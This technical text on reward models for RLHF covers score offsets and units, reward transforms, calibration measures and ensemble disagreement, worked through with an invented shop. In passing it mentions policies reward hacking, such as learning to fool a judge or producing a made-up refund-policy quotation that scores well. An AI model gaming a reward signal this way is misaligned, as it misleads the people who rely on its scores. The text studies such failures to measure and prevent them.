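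It should also link to the code. Lambert and colleagues print the reward-model loss as

$$L = \log\big(1+e^{\,r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}}\big),$$

which appears to have its sign reversed. The plain loss equals $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, so the rejected answer's score should come first. If the chosen reply scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.8, the correct loss is 0.26 and the printed one is 1.46. Training on the printed formula would teach the model to prefer worse answers. This is almost certainly a slip, and a team that copied it would notice as soon as its accuracy fell far below 50%.

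A developer who reads "Bradley–Terry with margins" could put $m$ inside the logarithm or in front of it, and the difference would be hard to catch because both versions would give respectable accuracy. How pairs are grouped can also matter. Lambert and colleagues mention variants that train on four answers at once or on batches of pairs from one prompt. If labellers rank nine replies to one complaint, the ranking contains 36 pairs, so that complaint counts 36 times as much as one with two replies unless the code corrects for it.

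A link to a commit, which identifies one exact version of the code, answers such questions, provided the team also keeps the configuration file with the settings for the run. The invented shop's card might have these entries:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss | Plain Bradley–Terry, averaged over pairs |
| Code | Repository, commit and configuration file |
| Margins | None |
| Label smoothing | None |
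| Penalty on scores | None |
| Epochs | One |
| Checkpoint | Lowest loss on 500 validation pairs, from five candidates |
| Random seed | 17 |

The seed determines the order of the data and the starting values of the new output layer. Writing "None" is clearer than leaving a blank, which could also mean that nobody checked.

### The score gauge

The score gauge is the convention that fixes the zero point and the unit of the scores. No amount of preference data can determine the zero point. Adding a number $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$ changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss, even if $c(x)$ is different for every prompt. Each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other.

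Adding $c(x)$ doesn't change the ideal policy either. For one prompt, the objective from reinforcement learning can be rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*),$$

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

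We can derive the best policy by writing the KL divergence as an average of log-ratios and moving $r/\beta$ inside the logarithm. This leaves a KL penalty between the policy and $\pi^*$ and the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Adding $c(x)$ to the scores multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels.

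The unit of the scores does affect $\pi^*$. The formula for $\pi^*$ contains the scores only as $r/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. For the two equally good replies in the discussion of ties, doubling the scores would raise the odds from 148 to 1 to about 22,000 to 1. A value of β copied from another project is therefore meaningless without the unit of the scores.

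Plain Bradley–Terry training does choose a unit when labels are noisy, because a gap then has to match the logarithm of the observed odds. Doubling a gap of 1.2 would change the prediction from 77% to 92%, and the labels would contradict it. With separable labels nothing contradicts it, so the unit depends on smoothing, penalties and training length. (A team can also rescale the scores afterwards, as part of calibration.)

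The unit affects the meaning of the spread of scores under the starting policy, which Razin and colleagues linked to the speed of training. Doubling the scores doubles their standard deviation without making the reward model any better at distinguishing between answers. The standard deviation per prompt divided by β is more useful. If the scores of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the ideal policy's mean score is $s^2/\beta$ higher, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. With $s$ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, that is 2.5 points and 12.5 nats. With $s$ at 0.1, it is 0.1 points and 0.5 nats, so the policy would hardly move. These estimates are rough because real scores have less regular tails.

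The spread also has to be measured across answers to the same prompt. If the zero point varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, and the scores within each prompt have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the standard deviation of all scores together is 3.04, almost all of it from the arbitrary zero points.

### Where the gauge matters

NVIDIA warns in its card for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward that a higher score means a better response only when the responses are to the same prompt. In the paper on the model, scores on RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one of its pair.

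Suppose the shop's scorer gives replies to greetings about 4 points and replies to refund disputes about −2. If 20% of prompts are greetings and the rest are refund disputes, the average score is −0.8. If greetings rise to 40%, the average rises to 0.4, and the training curve goes up even though the replies are no better. A rule that sends every reply scoring below zero to staff would send nearly all the refund replies and let rude greetings through.

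Clipping has a similar problem. If the shop caps scores at 3 to discourage reward hacking, a rude greeting with a score of 3.2 and a polite one with 4.8 both get 3, so the policy has no reason to be polite. On refund disputes the cap does nothing. Other uses of the scores are less sensitive:

| Use of the scores | Does the offset for each prompt matter? | Does the unit matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with one reward model | No | No |
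| Ideal policy under the standard objective | No | Yes, relative to β |
| Adding several reward models' scores | No | Yes, relative to each other |
| Comparing scores across prompts | Yes | No |
| Fixed thresholds and clipping | Yes | Yes |
| Nonlinear transforms | Yes | Yes |

(Offsets also differ between reward models trained separately on the same data, which complicates measures of their disagreement.)

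When a team adds scores, the offsets sum to another offset, which doesn't change the ideal policy, but the units of each score do affect it. If the shop adds a courtesy score to a score for following refund rules, and the courtesy model trained for longer on separable labels, courtesy will count for more even though nobody decided it should.

Even with matching units, a plain sum lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two qualities, each with its own reference answer. One reply has a 90% chance of beating each reference, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Both replies total about 4.4 in Bradley–Terry units, so training on the sum does not favour the reply that is good on both qualities.

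### Optimisers that remove the offset or the unit

Some training algorithms remove the offset from the reward model's scores, but not the unit, before the scores reach the policy. Wang and colleagues used REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline. They sampled four answers for each prompt and compared each answer's score with the average of the other three. If the scores are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, the best answer gets 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. Adding 10 to all four scores doesn't change this result.

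PPO usually relies on a critic, a second model that predicts future reward. Subtracting the critic's prediction removes the offset only to the extent that the critic has learned it, so a large offset can make training harder even though it doesn't change the ideal policy.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt and, in its usual form, divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes the unit as well as the offset. The four scores above become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, but so do scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03. If the reward model gives four replies to a greeting nearly equal scores, GRPO turns those tiny differences into as strong a signal as the large differences caused by a serious mistake about refunds. Doubling the scores also no longer has the same effect as halving β.

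Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that, for rewards of 0 or 1, rescaling each prompt separately has the same effect on the ideal policy as using a different β for each prompt. They use this to train for at least one success in $k$ attempts instead of success on a single attempt. The required multiplier for a prompt is $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the ideal policy's chance of success on one attempt. For $k=4$, it is 2.9 on a prompt with a 10% chance of success and 0.004 on one with a 90% chance. A seemingly routine normalisation step can therefore determine which prompts the policy learns from, so the card should name the optimiser and its normalisation next to the unit.

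### Fixing the zero point

The simplest way to fix the zero point is to choose a reference answer for each prompt and subtract its score, which cancels the unknown $c(x)$. If the shop's reference is its standard apology, a score of zero means "as good as the standard apology", and a score of 1.2 means a labeller would prefer the reply to the apology about 77% of the time. This probability is correct only if the unit is right, and it would be too high for a model trained with a margin loss or for too long.

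A team can also sample several replies to each prompt from the reference policy and subtract their average score from the reward model's scores for that prompt. The invented shop samples 16 replies per prompt. A score of zero then matches the average reply from the policy before training. If the shop changes the reference policy, old and new scores are no longer comparable, so the card has to name the exact checkpoint.

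Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether the zero point matters when a team transforms the scores. They replaced each score with

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats a reference. This transform gives little extra reward to answers that are already good. Raw scores would favour an answer that beats the reference 99.9% of the time over one that beats it 99% of the time by a factor of 10, when β is 1. With the transform, the factor is 1.01. Adding transformed scores also favours answers that are good at everything. In the example of two qualities, the balanced reply gets an advantage of about 1.8 to 1. This is the ratio of the two replies' chances of beating both references, if judgements of the two qualities are independent for a given reply.

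For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting policy and used the 85th percentile of the scores. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at several values of β and compared policies at the same KL divergence. The transformed scores gave better results at every divergence, according to two judges not used in training.

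Their ablation is the best evidence in this section that the gauge matters. Centring the scores without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the derivation. Using the log-sigmoid without centring, which treats zero as the reference for every prompt, gave worse results than raw scores. The log-sigmoid helped only when combined with centring, which makes zero a meaningful reference. The reward model had only 220 million parameters and the ablation covered only helpfulness, but the result follows so directly from the mathematics that it would be surprising if larger models behaved differently.

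Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a similar method called Preference As Reward. It leaves out the logarithm and uses $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, averaged over one or more reference answers. The reward is the predicted probability of beating the reference, so it lies between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare its answers with the starting policy's:

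| Method | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.1% |
| Penalty when training the reward model | 0.0% |
| Scores clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% |
| Scores divided by their standard deviation after subtracting the mean | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid with an 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% |
| Scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% |

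In a separate test of several S-shaped functions, centred versions beat uncentred ones consistently. That agrees with the earlier ablation.

The ranking of methods is harder to interpret, because every run used the same KL coefficient, 0.005, while the transforms changed the scale of the scores. The sigmoid's slope near zero is a quarter, so it shrinks small differences in score to a quarter of their size, and the coefficient acts like 0.02. At a centred score of 3, it acts like 0.11. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores also improved the win rate. Rescaling scores to the range from 0 to 1 does little more than change their scale, and it came within four points of their method. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger KL penalty rather than the shape of the curve. Using a single coefficient may also explain why the log-sigmoid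 did so much worse here than in the PaLM 2 experiments, because it hardly shrinks differences between scores below the reference.

Fu and colleagues emphasise a different benefit, which is that bounded rewards make the critic easier to train. They support this with the finding that the effect was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. But GRPO also removes the unit, so the smaller effect could also be explained by the change of unit. They acknowledge that the method does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run and that its benefit was less clear on Qwen3-4B-Base, where raw scores didn't cause a collapse. A comparison at matched KL divergence would distinguish between the two explanations.

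### Labelled anchors

Comparing a reply with a reference answer shows only whether the reply is better than the reference. To judge whether the reply is good enough, a team needs anchors, which are absolute labels such as "acceptable" or "excellent" that mean the same thing for every prompt.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, work out how many anchors a more flexible kind of reward model needs. Their Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, to represent disagreement between people. The probability that one answer beats another is

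$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves this probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore leave the unit open as well as the zero point, even when labels are noisy.

Two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, are enough to fix both. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that people judge an answer to be above each threshold, and let $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(q_2)$. Then

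$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

Suppose the shop sets "acceptable" at 0 and "excellent" at 1. If 84% of people find a reply acceptable and 31% find it excellent, $z_1$ is 0.99 and $z_2$ is −0.50, so $s$ and $r$ are both about 0.67. The values 0 and 1 are still a convention, but the labels give them a meaning that a later team can check.

The proof is sound under its assumptions, but the experiments are weaker evidence for anchors. The datasets had no suitable absolute labels, so Fang and colleagues used labels from another reward model or from language-model judges. On the MultiPref dataset, the model with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the same kind of model without anchors and 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model. On a second benchmark, it scored slightly lower than the Bradley–Terry model (58.2%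 against 59.3%). The baselines did not have DeepSeek's judgements, so some of the RewardBench gain may come from the extra information rather than a better gauge.

Anchoring is also circular when the anchors come from another reward model. Fang and colleagues subtracted one overall mean from that model's scores and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles. If that model was trained on comparisons, its scores have offsets that vary arbitrarily between prompts, and so do the anchors. Most answers to a prompt with a high offset would then be labelled "excellent". Human labels would avoid this if labellers applied the same standard to every prompt.

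The plain Bradley–Terry model has a fixed amount of noise, so by the same reasoning a single threshold is enough to set its zero point. The shop could have labellers mark a few hundred replies, spread over every type of prompt, as acceptable or not. It could then check whether replies with the same centred score are acceptable equally often on greetings and on refund disputes. If they aren't, the shop shouldn't use one cut-off for both.

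## Calibration

Once a developer has fixed the zero point and unit of a reward model's scores, it can check whether they are calibrated. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a scorer makes many predictions at 75%, about 75% of them should come true. But researchers who work on reward models use the word for at least four different properties, and a reward model can have one without the others.

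### Four meanings of "calibrated"

| Scores match | Example | Data needed for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers' choices | A gap of 1.1 means that 75% of labellers prefer the first reply | Verdicts on pairs |
| The chance of being correct | 75% of answers with a score of 0.75 are correct | Answers known to be right or wrong |
| A human rating scale | People give answers with a score of 4 an average of 4 out of 5 | Ratings |
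| Rank among the reference policy's answers | An answer with a score of 0.75 outscores 75% of the reference policy's answers to the prompt | Samples from the reference policy, but no labels |

The Bradley–Terry formula makes the claim about choices. The claim about correctness suits maths and code, where an answer is right or wrong.

The claim about ratings can be weaker than it sounds. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to score generated videos from 1 to 5. They want to prevent "scalar drift", in which scores bunch together near the top of the scale or shift when someone rewords the request. Giving an off-the-shelf model a rubric raised the standard deviation of its scores on 240 videos from 0.26 to 0.47, but the scores still differed from people's ratings. Their calibration loss compares only the gap between two videos' scores with the gap between people's ratings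 of them, so two videos rated 4 and 3 can score 2 and 1 without penalty. They chose this loss because they had only 30 pairs for each quality and expected a model trained on absolute ratings to overfit.

The claim about rank is even weaker. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer's calibrated reward as the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that it outscores, counting ties as half. Computing this takes no labels, and even random scores would count as calibrated once converted to ranks, so this kind of calibration can't show that the reward model is right.

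Along with the calibration claim, a card should name the population it was tested on and the source of the labels. In the earlier example, the shop's staff preferred a brisk reply 90% of the time and its customers 20% of the time, and the pooled labels gave 62%. A prediction of 62% is perfectly calibrated for that mixture, but it is 28 points too low for staff and 42 points too high for customers. The shop could write "predicted preference probabilities, tested on 2,000 pairs of the reference policy's replies to May's customer messages, against single verdicts from support staff". It should also say whether it dropped ties before testing, since dropping them changes the observed frequencies.

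### Reliability diagrams, calibration error and the Brier score

A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins, often ten of equal width. Each point shows one bin's average predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its predictions that came true on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, with an average prediction of $c_b$ and an observed frequency of $f_b$, then

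$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|f_b - c_b|.$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Suppose the invented shop has 1,000 pairs on which its scorer gives the higher-scoring reply a 0.9 chance of winning, and labellers prefer that reply in 750 of them. This bin's point is at (0.9, 0.75), well below the diagonal, so the scorer is overconfident. The gap of 15 percentage points is much larger than the sampling error of about ±2.7 points. The ECE is 0.15 and the Brier score is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9² = 0.21. Predicting 0.75 for the same pairs would have lowered the Brier score to 0.1875. The difference of 0.0225 is the square of the 0.15 error.

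Whether a reward model looks overconfident depends on what the team counts as a label. Suppose the model gives its preferred response a probability of about 0.9 on every pair, but only 75% of labellers agree with its choice. It is overconfident about individual labels. If the labellers judge independently, however, a majority of five will agree with it about 90% of the time, so the same predictions will look almost perfectly calibrated against majority votes. Teams that train and test on majority votes should say so in the model card, because readers may take 0.9 to mean that nine people out of ten would agree.

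### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for overconfidence is to divide every score gap by one number, called the temperature. A prediction of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Dividing by a temperature of 2.0 gives 1.10, and the logistic function turns that into 0.75, which is what the shop observed. The ranking of replies stays the same.

The optimal policy depends on the scores only through their ratio to β, so when the correction halves the scores, the shop must also halve β, say from 0.1 to 0.05, to keep that policy unchanged. The correction still lets people read the scores as probabilities, and it puts scores from two calibrated reward models in the same unit before the shop adds them.

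One temperature fits every bin only if all the reward gaps are too large by the same factor. Suppose the shop also has 1,000 pairs predicted at 0.6, and labellers agree on exactly 600. A temperature of 2.0 lowers those predictions to 0.55. The ECE over both bins falls from 0.075 to 0.025, but the 0.6 bin, which was accurate, is now 0.05 too low. Fitting the temperature to all 2,000 pairs by maximum likelihood would give about 1.9.

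A bin's average can hide larger errors within slices of the data. The 1,000 pairs predicted at 0.9 might consist of 500 greetings, on which labellers agree 90% of the time, and 500 refund disputes, on which they agree 60% of the time. Before the correction, the scorer was exactly right on greetings and 30 points too confident on disputes. Afterwards it is 15 points off on both, so the average error across the two slices is still 15 points. The shop would need a temperature of 1.0 for greetings and about 5.4 for refund disputes. Separate temperatures do change the ideal policy, because no single adjustment to β can undo them, so the card should list every temperature and the data used to fit it, along with the ECE for each slice.

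Platt scaling adds a second parameter, replacing $p$ with $\sigma(a\,\text{logit}(p)+b)$, where $\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The shift $b$ is useful when a judge generally overestimates how likely answers are to be correct. It makes no sense for comparisons, because it would favour whichever answer happens to come first.

### Why calibration and accuracy differ

Labeller disagreement limits accuracy. If labellers split three to one on every pair, a scorer that always picks the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen labeller only 75% of the time. It can still be perfectly calibrated if it assigns that choice a probability of 0.75. In general, if a share $q$ of labellers prefers the first answer in a pair, the highest possible accuracy is the average of $\max(q, 1-q)$ over all pairs, and the lowest possible Brier score is the average of $q(1-q)$.

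Papers often report how often two labellers agree, but the highest possible accuracy can be above that rate. If two independent labellers agree on 77% of pairs, the limit is between 77% and 87%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. Balashankar and colleagues evaluate their policies with an automated judge that is 76% to 78% accurate, which they defend by noting that human agreement on their tasks was often below 77%. That is a fair reason not to expect 95%, but the judge could still be as much as ten points below the limit.

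Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking, either. Suppose another of the shop's scorers uses only length and gives the longer reply a 0.6 chance of winning. If longer replies win 60% of the time, its ECE is zero, even though it has learned nothing about refunds or courtesy. Its Brier score is 0.24, worse than the overconfident scorer's 0.21. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) refuse to rank methods by ECE in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. A card should give the Brier score and accuracy next to the ECE.

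### Reward models on RewardBench 2

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out the Ties domain. To get the probability that answer $i$ is the best of a prompt's four answers, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers:

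$$P(i\ \text{is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r_j}}.$$

They then pooled the probabilities for all four answers to every prompt, sorted them into ten bins of equal width and calculated the ECE. Well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate, although the relationship was imperfect. Calibration was more closely related to the overall benchmark score than to the score in any single domain. Among the domains, the relationship was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for maths and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that small errors in maths or instruction following make an answer completely wrong, so a model's confidence is less informative in those domains.

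Part of the correlation between ECE and accuracy could come from how ECE is calculated. If the gaps between a reward model's scores are so large that it always gives one answer a probability near 1 and the others near 0, its ECE on this test is half its error rate. For example, an error rate of 20% gives an ECE of 0.10. Among such models, ECE and accuracy would be perfectly correlated, so ECE would add no information. To find out how much calibration adds, Thies and colleagues could give each reward model its own best temperature and then compare the models again.

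Every prompt in the test also has a known best answer, so the test can't show whether a reward model predicts 60% when 60% of people agree. The paper's formula needs checking before reuse, because the appendix prints it without the exponentials. For scores of 2.0, 0.8, −1.0 and −1.2, the printed version gives the first answer a probability of 333%, while the correct one gives 72%. The omission is probably a slip, since the paper explains elsewhere that models often output the logarithm of the quantity in the formula.

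Thies and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated on every pair and still give wrong probabilities for which answer is best, and that the reverse can also happen. In two small ranking datasets, one on political parties and one on films, they also found that classifiers trained on pairs were well calibrated for pairs but became poorly calibrated after conversion into Plackett–Luce scores. If the shop keeps the best of 16 replies, it should therefore test the predicted chance that each reply is the best of the group, as well as plotting a reliability diagram for pairs.

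### InfAlign's plots

Balashankar and colleagues report that reward models are typically miscalibrated. They sampled 100 answers from the reference policy for each of 10 random prompts, scored them with one reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts the points were far from a straight line, and the shape varied between prompts.

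Ten prompts and one reward model are weak evidence for a claim about reward models in general. More importantly, a curve in this plot may not be an error. Bradley–Terry scores measure log-odds, which need not rise in proportion to rank. If most replies to a prompt are similar and a few are terrible, even a scorer that predicts labellers' choices perfectly will produce a curve.

Converting scores to ranks gives β the same effect on every prompt during training, because ranks don't depend on the zero point or unit of the scores. If no two answers have equal scores, an ideal policy trained on ranks with β at 0.1 moves 1.3 nats from the reference policy on each prompt, and its answers outscore an average of 90% of the reference policy's. But ranks discard the size of the differences between scores. If 100 replies to a greeting are equally good and their scores differ only slightly, the highest-scoring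 reply still gets a reward near 1 and the lowest gets one near 0.

Estimating ranks also takes many samples. With 100 reference answers per prompt, the paper's error bound guarantees with 95% probability that no estimated rank is off by more than 14 percentage points. With the shop's 16 sampled replies, the bound is 34 points.

In the experiments, ranks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same trade-off on summaries. The policy and the reward model were both versions of PaLM 2 S, and a larger PaLM 2 model, rather than people, judged which responses won. The results support using ranks as a training signal, but they don't show that the scores match people's choices.

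### Chatbot Arena ratings

A team can also calibrate at the level of whole policies. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and the site converts their votes into Elo ratings. From these ratings one can calculate how often one chatbot should beat another:

$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\text{Elo}_R-\text{Elo}_O)/400}}.$$

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared this figure with the average win probability that a reward model gives to chatbot $O$ over a reference chatbot $R$. Some policies, such as Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, scored much higher than their ratings justified. The overrated policies had all gone through preference optimisation, which suggests but doesn't prove that they had learned features that reward models score highly.

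The correction adds a single offset to every score of the overrated policy so that its average win probability matches the Elo prediction. Suppose a policy is rated 100 points below its opponent. It should win 36% of the time, but the reward model gives it 80%. If the score gap is the same on every prompt, the offset is about −1.96. Zhu and colleagues applied their offset to pairs of answers from the SimPO model and GPT-4o-mini to 20,000 prompts, worked out the new winner of each pair, and fine-tuned the reward model on the results. They also fine-tuned a control version on the original winners.

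| Reward model | Initial mismatch | RM-Bench before | Control | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

The mismatch is the difference between the two win probabilities, divided by the larger of $P(O)$ and $1-P(O)$. The correction helped Skywork most, especially on chat questions, where its score rose from 68.7 to 73.9. BTRM, which had little mismatch to correct, scored slightly lower after the correction. Mistral's gain was no larger than its control's. The differences are small, and the table has no error bars. A policy trained on preferences from the corrected Skywork model gained 2.4 points over its starting point on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

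One offset can match the average and still be wrong for particular kinds of prompt. If the SimPO model is better than GPT-4o-mini at recipes and worse at code, the offset lowers its scores equally on both. Another problem is that Zhu and colleagues fit the offset to average probabilities but then pick the higher-scoring answer as the winner of each pair. If the gap after correction were −0.58 on every prompt, the average probability would be the intended 36%, but the policy would lose every comparison in the new training data. Real gaps vary, so the effect is less extreme, and a card could report the share of wins in the relabelled data as a check. The target also comes from Chatbot Arena's users and prompts, and the shop's customers may have different preferences. Finally, a policy in the middle of training has no Elo rating, so nobody can calculate its offset.

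### Calibration during training

All of these tests use fixed answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration on the answers a policy gave during training. Their reward was the probability that a 27-billion-parameter judge assigned to "the final answer is correct". They fitted two Platt parameters on 1,024 answers that four other language models gave to maths problems, then froze the parameters. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO for 100 steps and gave 256 answers per step, or 25,600 in total. They checked these against an answer key, which played no part in the reward.

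In a second run, the reward came from a comparison judge with the same underlying language model and the same calibration procedure, except that its probabilities came from ordinary next-token predictions:

| Measure | Their judge | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Policy's accuracy on MATH500 (72.2% before training) | 76.8% | 75.5% |

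The average reward from their judge stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, while the other judge's stayed 9 to 13 points below. Neither gap widened, as it would have if the policy were learning to fool the judge.

Halving the calibration error did not clearly produce a better policy. The 1.3-point difference on MATH500 has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57% of groups all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so neither judge gave a useful signal there. Another likely reason is that much of the error came from scores being too low on average, and GRPO cancels any shift that is the same for every answer to a prompt.

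The experiment covers only one small policy, one random seed and maths problems with checkable answers, and the judge is about 16 times larger than the policy. Each judge scored the answers from its own run, so the two columns come from slightly different samples. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the judge.

Their results on other tasks show why the population belongs on the card. When they trained the policy only on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed, the judge went from slightly underconfident to overconfident, predicting 28% on average when 17% of answers were correct. On code, the parameters fitted to maths gave an ECE of 0.142, and refitting them with 100 code labels reduced it to 0.090. When they passed the raw scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B through the logistic function, the average prediction was 90%, while 47% of answers were correct. This gap is weak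 evidence about the model's quality, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary.

In the ideal case, calibration on held-out data remains informative after the policy changes, contrary to what sceptics argue. The ideal policy reweights a prompt's answers by score alone, so answers with equal scores keep their relative proportions. If 80% of the replies at some score were acceptable before training, 80% still are afterwards. The same is true of best-of-n sampling. In both cases, the reward model must be calibrated at every score for every prompt, not just on average.

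In practice, the sceptics have a good point, because the scores that matter after training are rare before it. Suppose the shop uses 1,000 replies from the reference policy to test its scorer's estimates of the chance that a reply is acceptable. Only five replies get an estimate above 0.95, and people accept all five. The true acceptance rate for such replies could still be as low as 55%. If it were, and the estimates averaged 0.97, this bin would add only 0.002 to the ECE. If training then moved 60% of replies into the bin, it would add 0.25. Real training also departs from the ideal, since some high-scoring answers may be much easier for a policy to learn than others. For example, a made-up quotation from the refund policy is easier to produce than a correct one.

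Checks during training supply labels where the held-out data has almost none. The shop could take 200 replies from the top bin at each checkpoint and have labellers judge them without seeing the scores. If 75% are acceptable, the margin of error is about 6 points, enough to detect a fall from 97%. Maths replies can be labelled without human effort, but for customer service someone has to read 200 replies each time. The check can't reveal errors that the labellers miss, such as an invented delivery date when they can't see the order.

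## Disagreement within an ensemble

Checking calibration during training requires people to read replies at every checkpoint. Researchers have looked for a warning sign that needs no labels, and the usual candidate is ensemble disagreement. An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models that score the same replies, and its disagreement is the spread of those scores.

### What the spread measures

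Disagreement between models is different from disagreement between labellers. In the invented shop, 62% of labellers preferred a brisk reply, so five reward models trained on enough of their labels would all predict about 62%, even though the labellers were divided. No training label covered gift cards, so when a customer asks about them, the five models' predictions for a reply could range from 40% to 95%, even if every labeller would prefer that reply. The labellers' kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric and the models' kind is called epistemic, and more labels reduce only the epistemic kind.

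A single reward model's predicted probability combines disagreement between labellers with uncertainty from limited training data. A prediction of 62% could mean that labellers disagree, or that the model was trained on few similar replies. The variance in Fang and colleagues' Gaussian reward model represents only disagreement between people, so it can't replace an ensemble's spread.

### What differs between the members

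The spread can reveal only the uncertainty that comes from whatever the team varied, so a card should name both what differs between members and what they share:

| What differs | What changes | What the members still share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Starting values of the output layer, order of the data | Base model, labels, rubric |
| Training sample | The comparisons each member learns from | Base model, labellers, rubric |
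| Pretraining seed | The base model's starting weights and its sample of text | Architecture, source of the text, labels, rubric |
| Base model | Architecture, text and often the developer | Labels, rubric and probably much of the text |

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) provides the best evidence that the choice of seeds matters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained the T5 language model five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. This gave 25 reward models for each size and task, with almost equal accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, accuracy on helpfulness averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed were more likely to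 overrate each other's top choices. The models also agreed less on the policy's answers as reinforcement learning went on, especially if their pretraining seeds differed.

An ensemble built on base models from different developers may be less diverse than it appears. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Both papers examined answers to questions rather than reward scores, so applying their results to reward models is only a plausible inference.

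### Aligning the scores

Suppose one member scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, while another scores them at 5 and 4. Both score A 1 point higher than B, so their Bradley–Terry predictions are identical. The 3-point difference between their scores for each answer is an offset, which comparisons can't determine.

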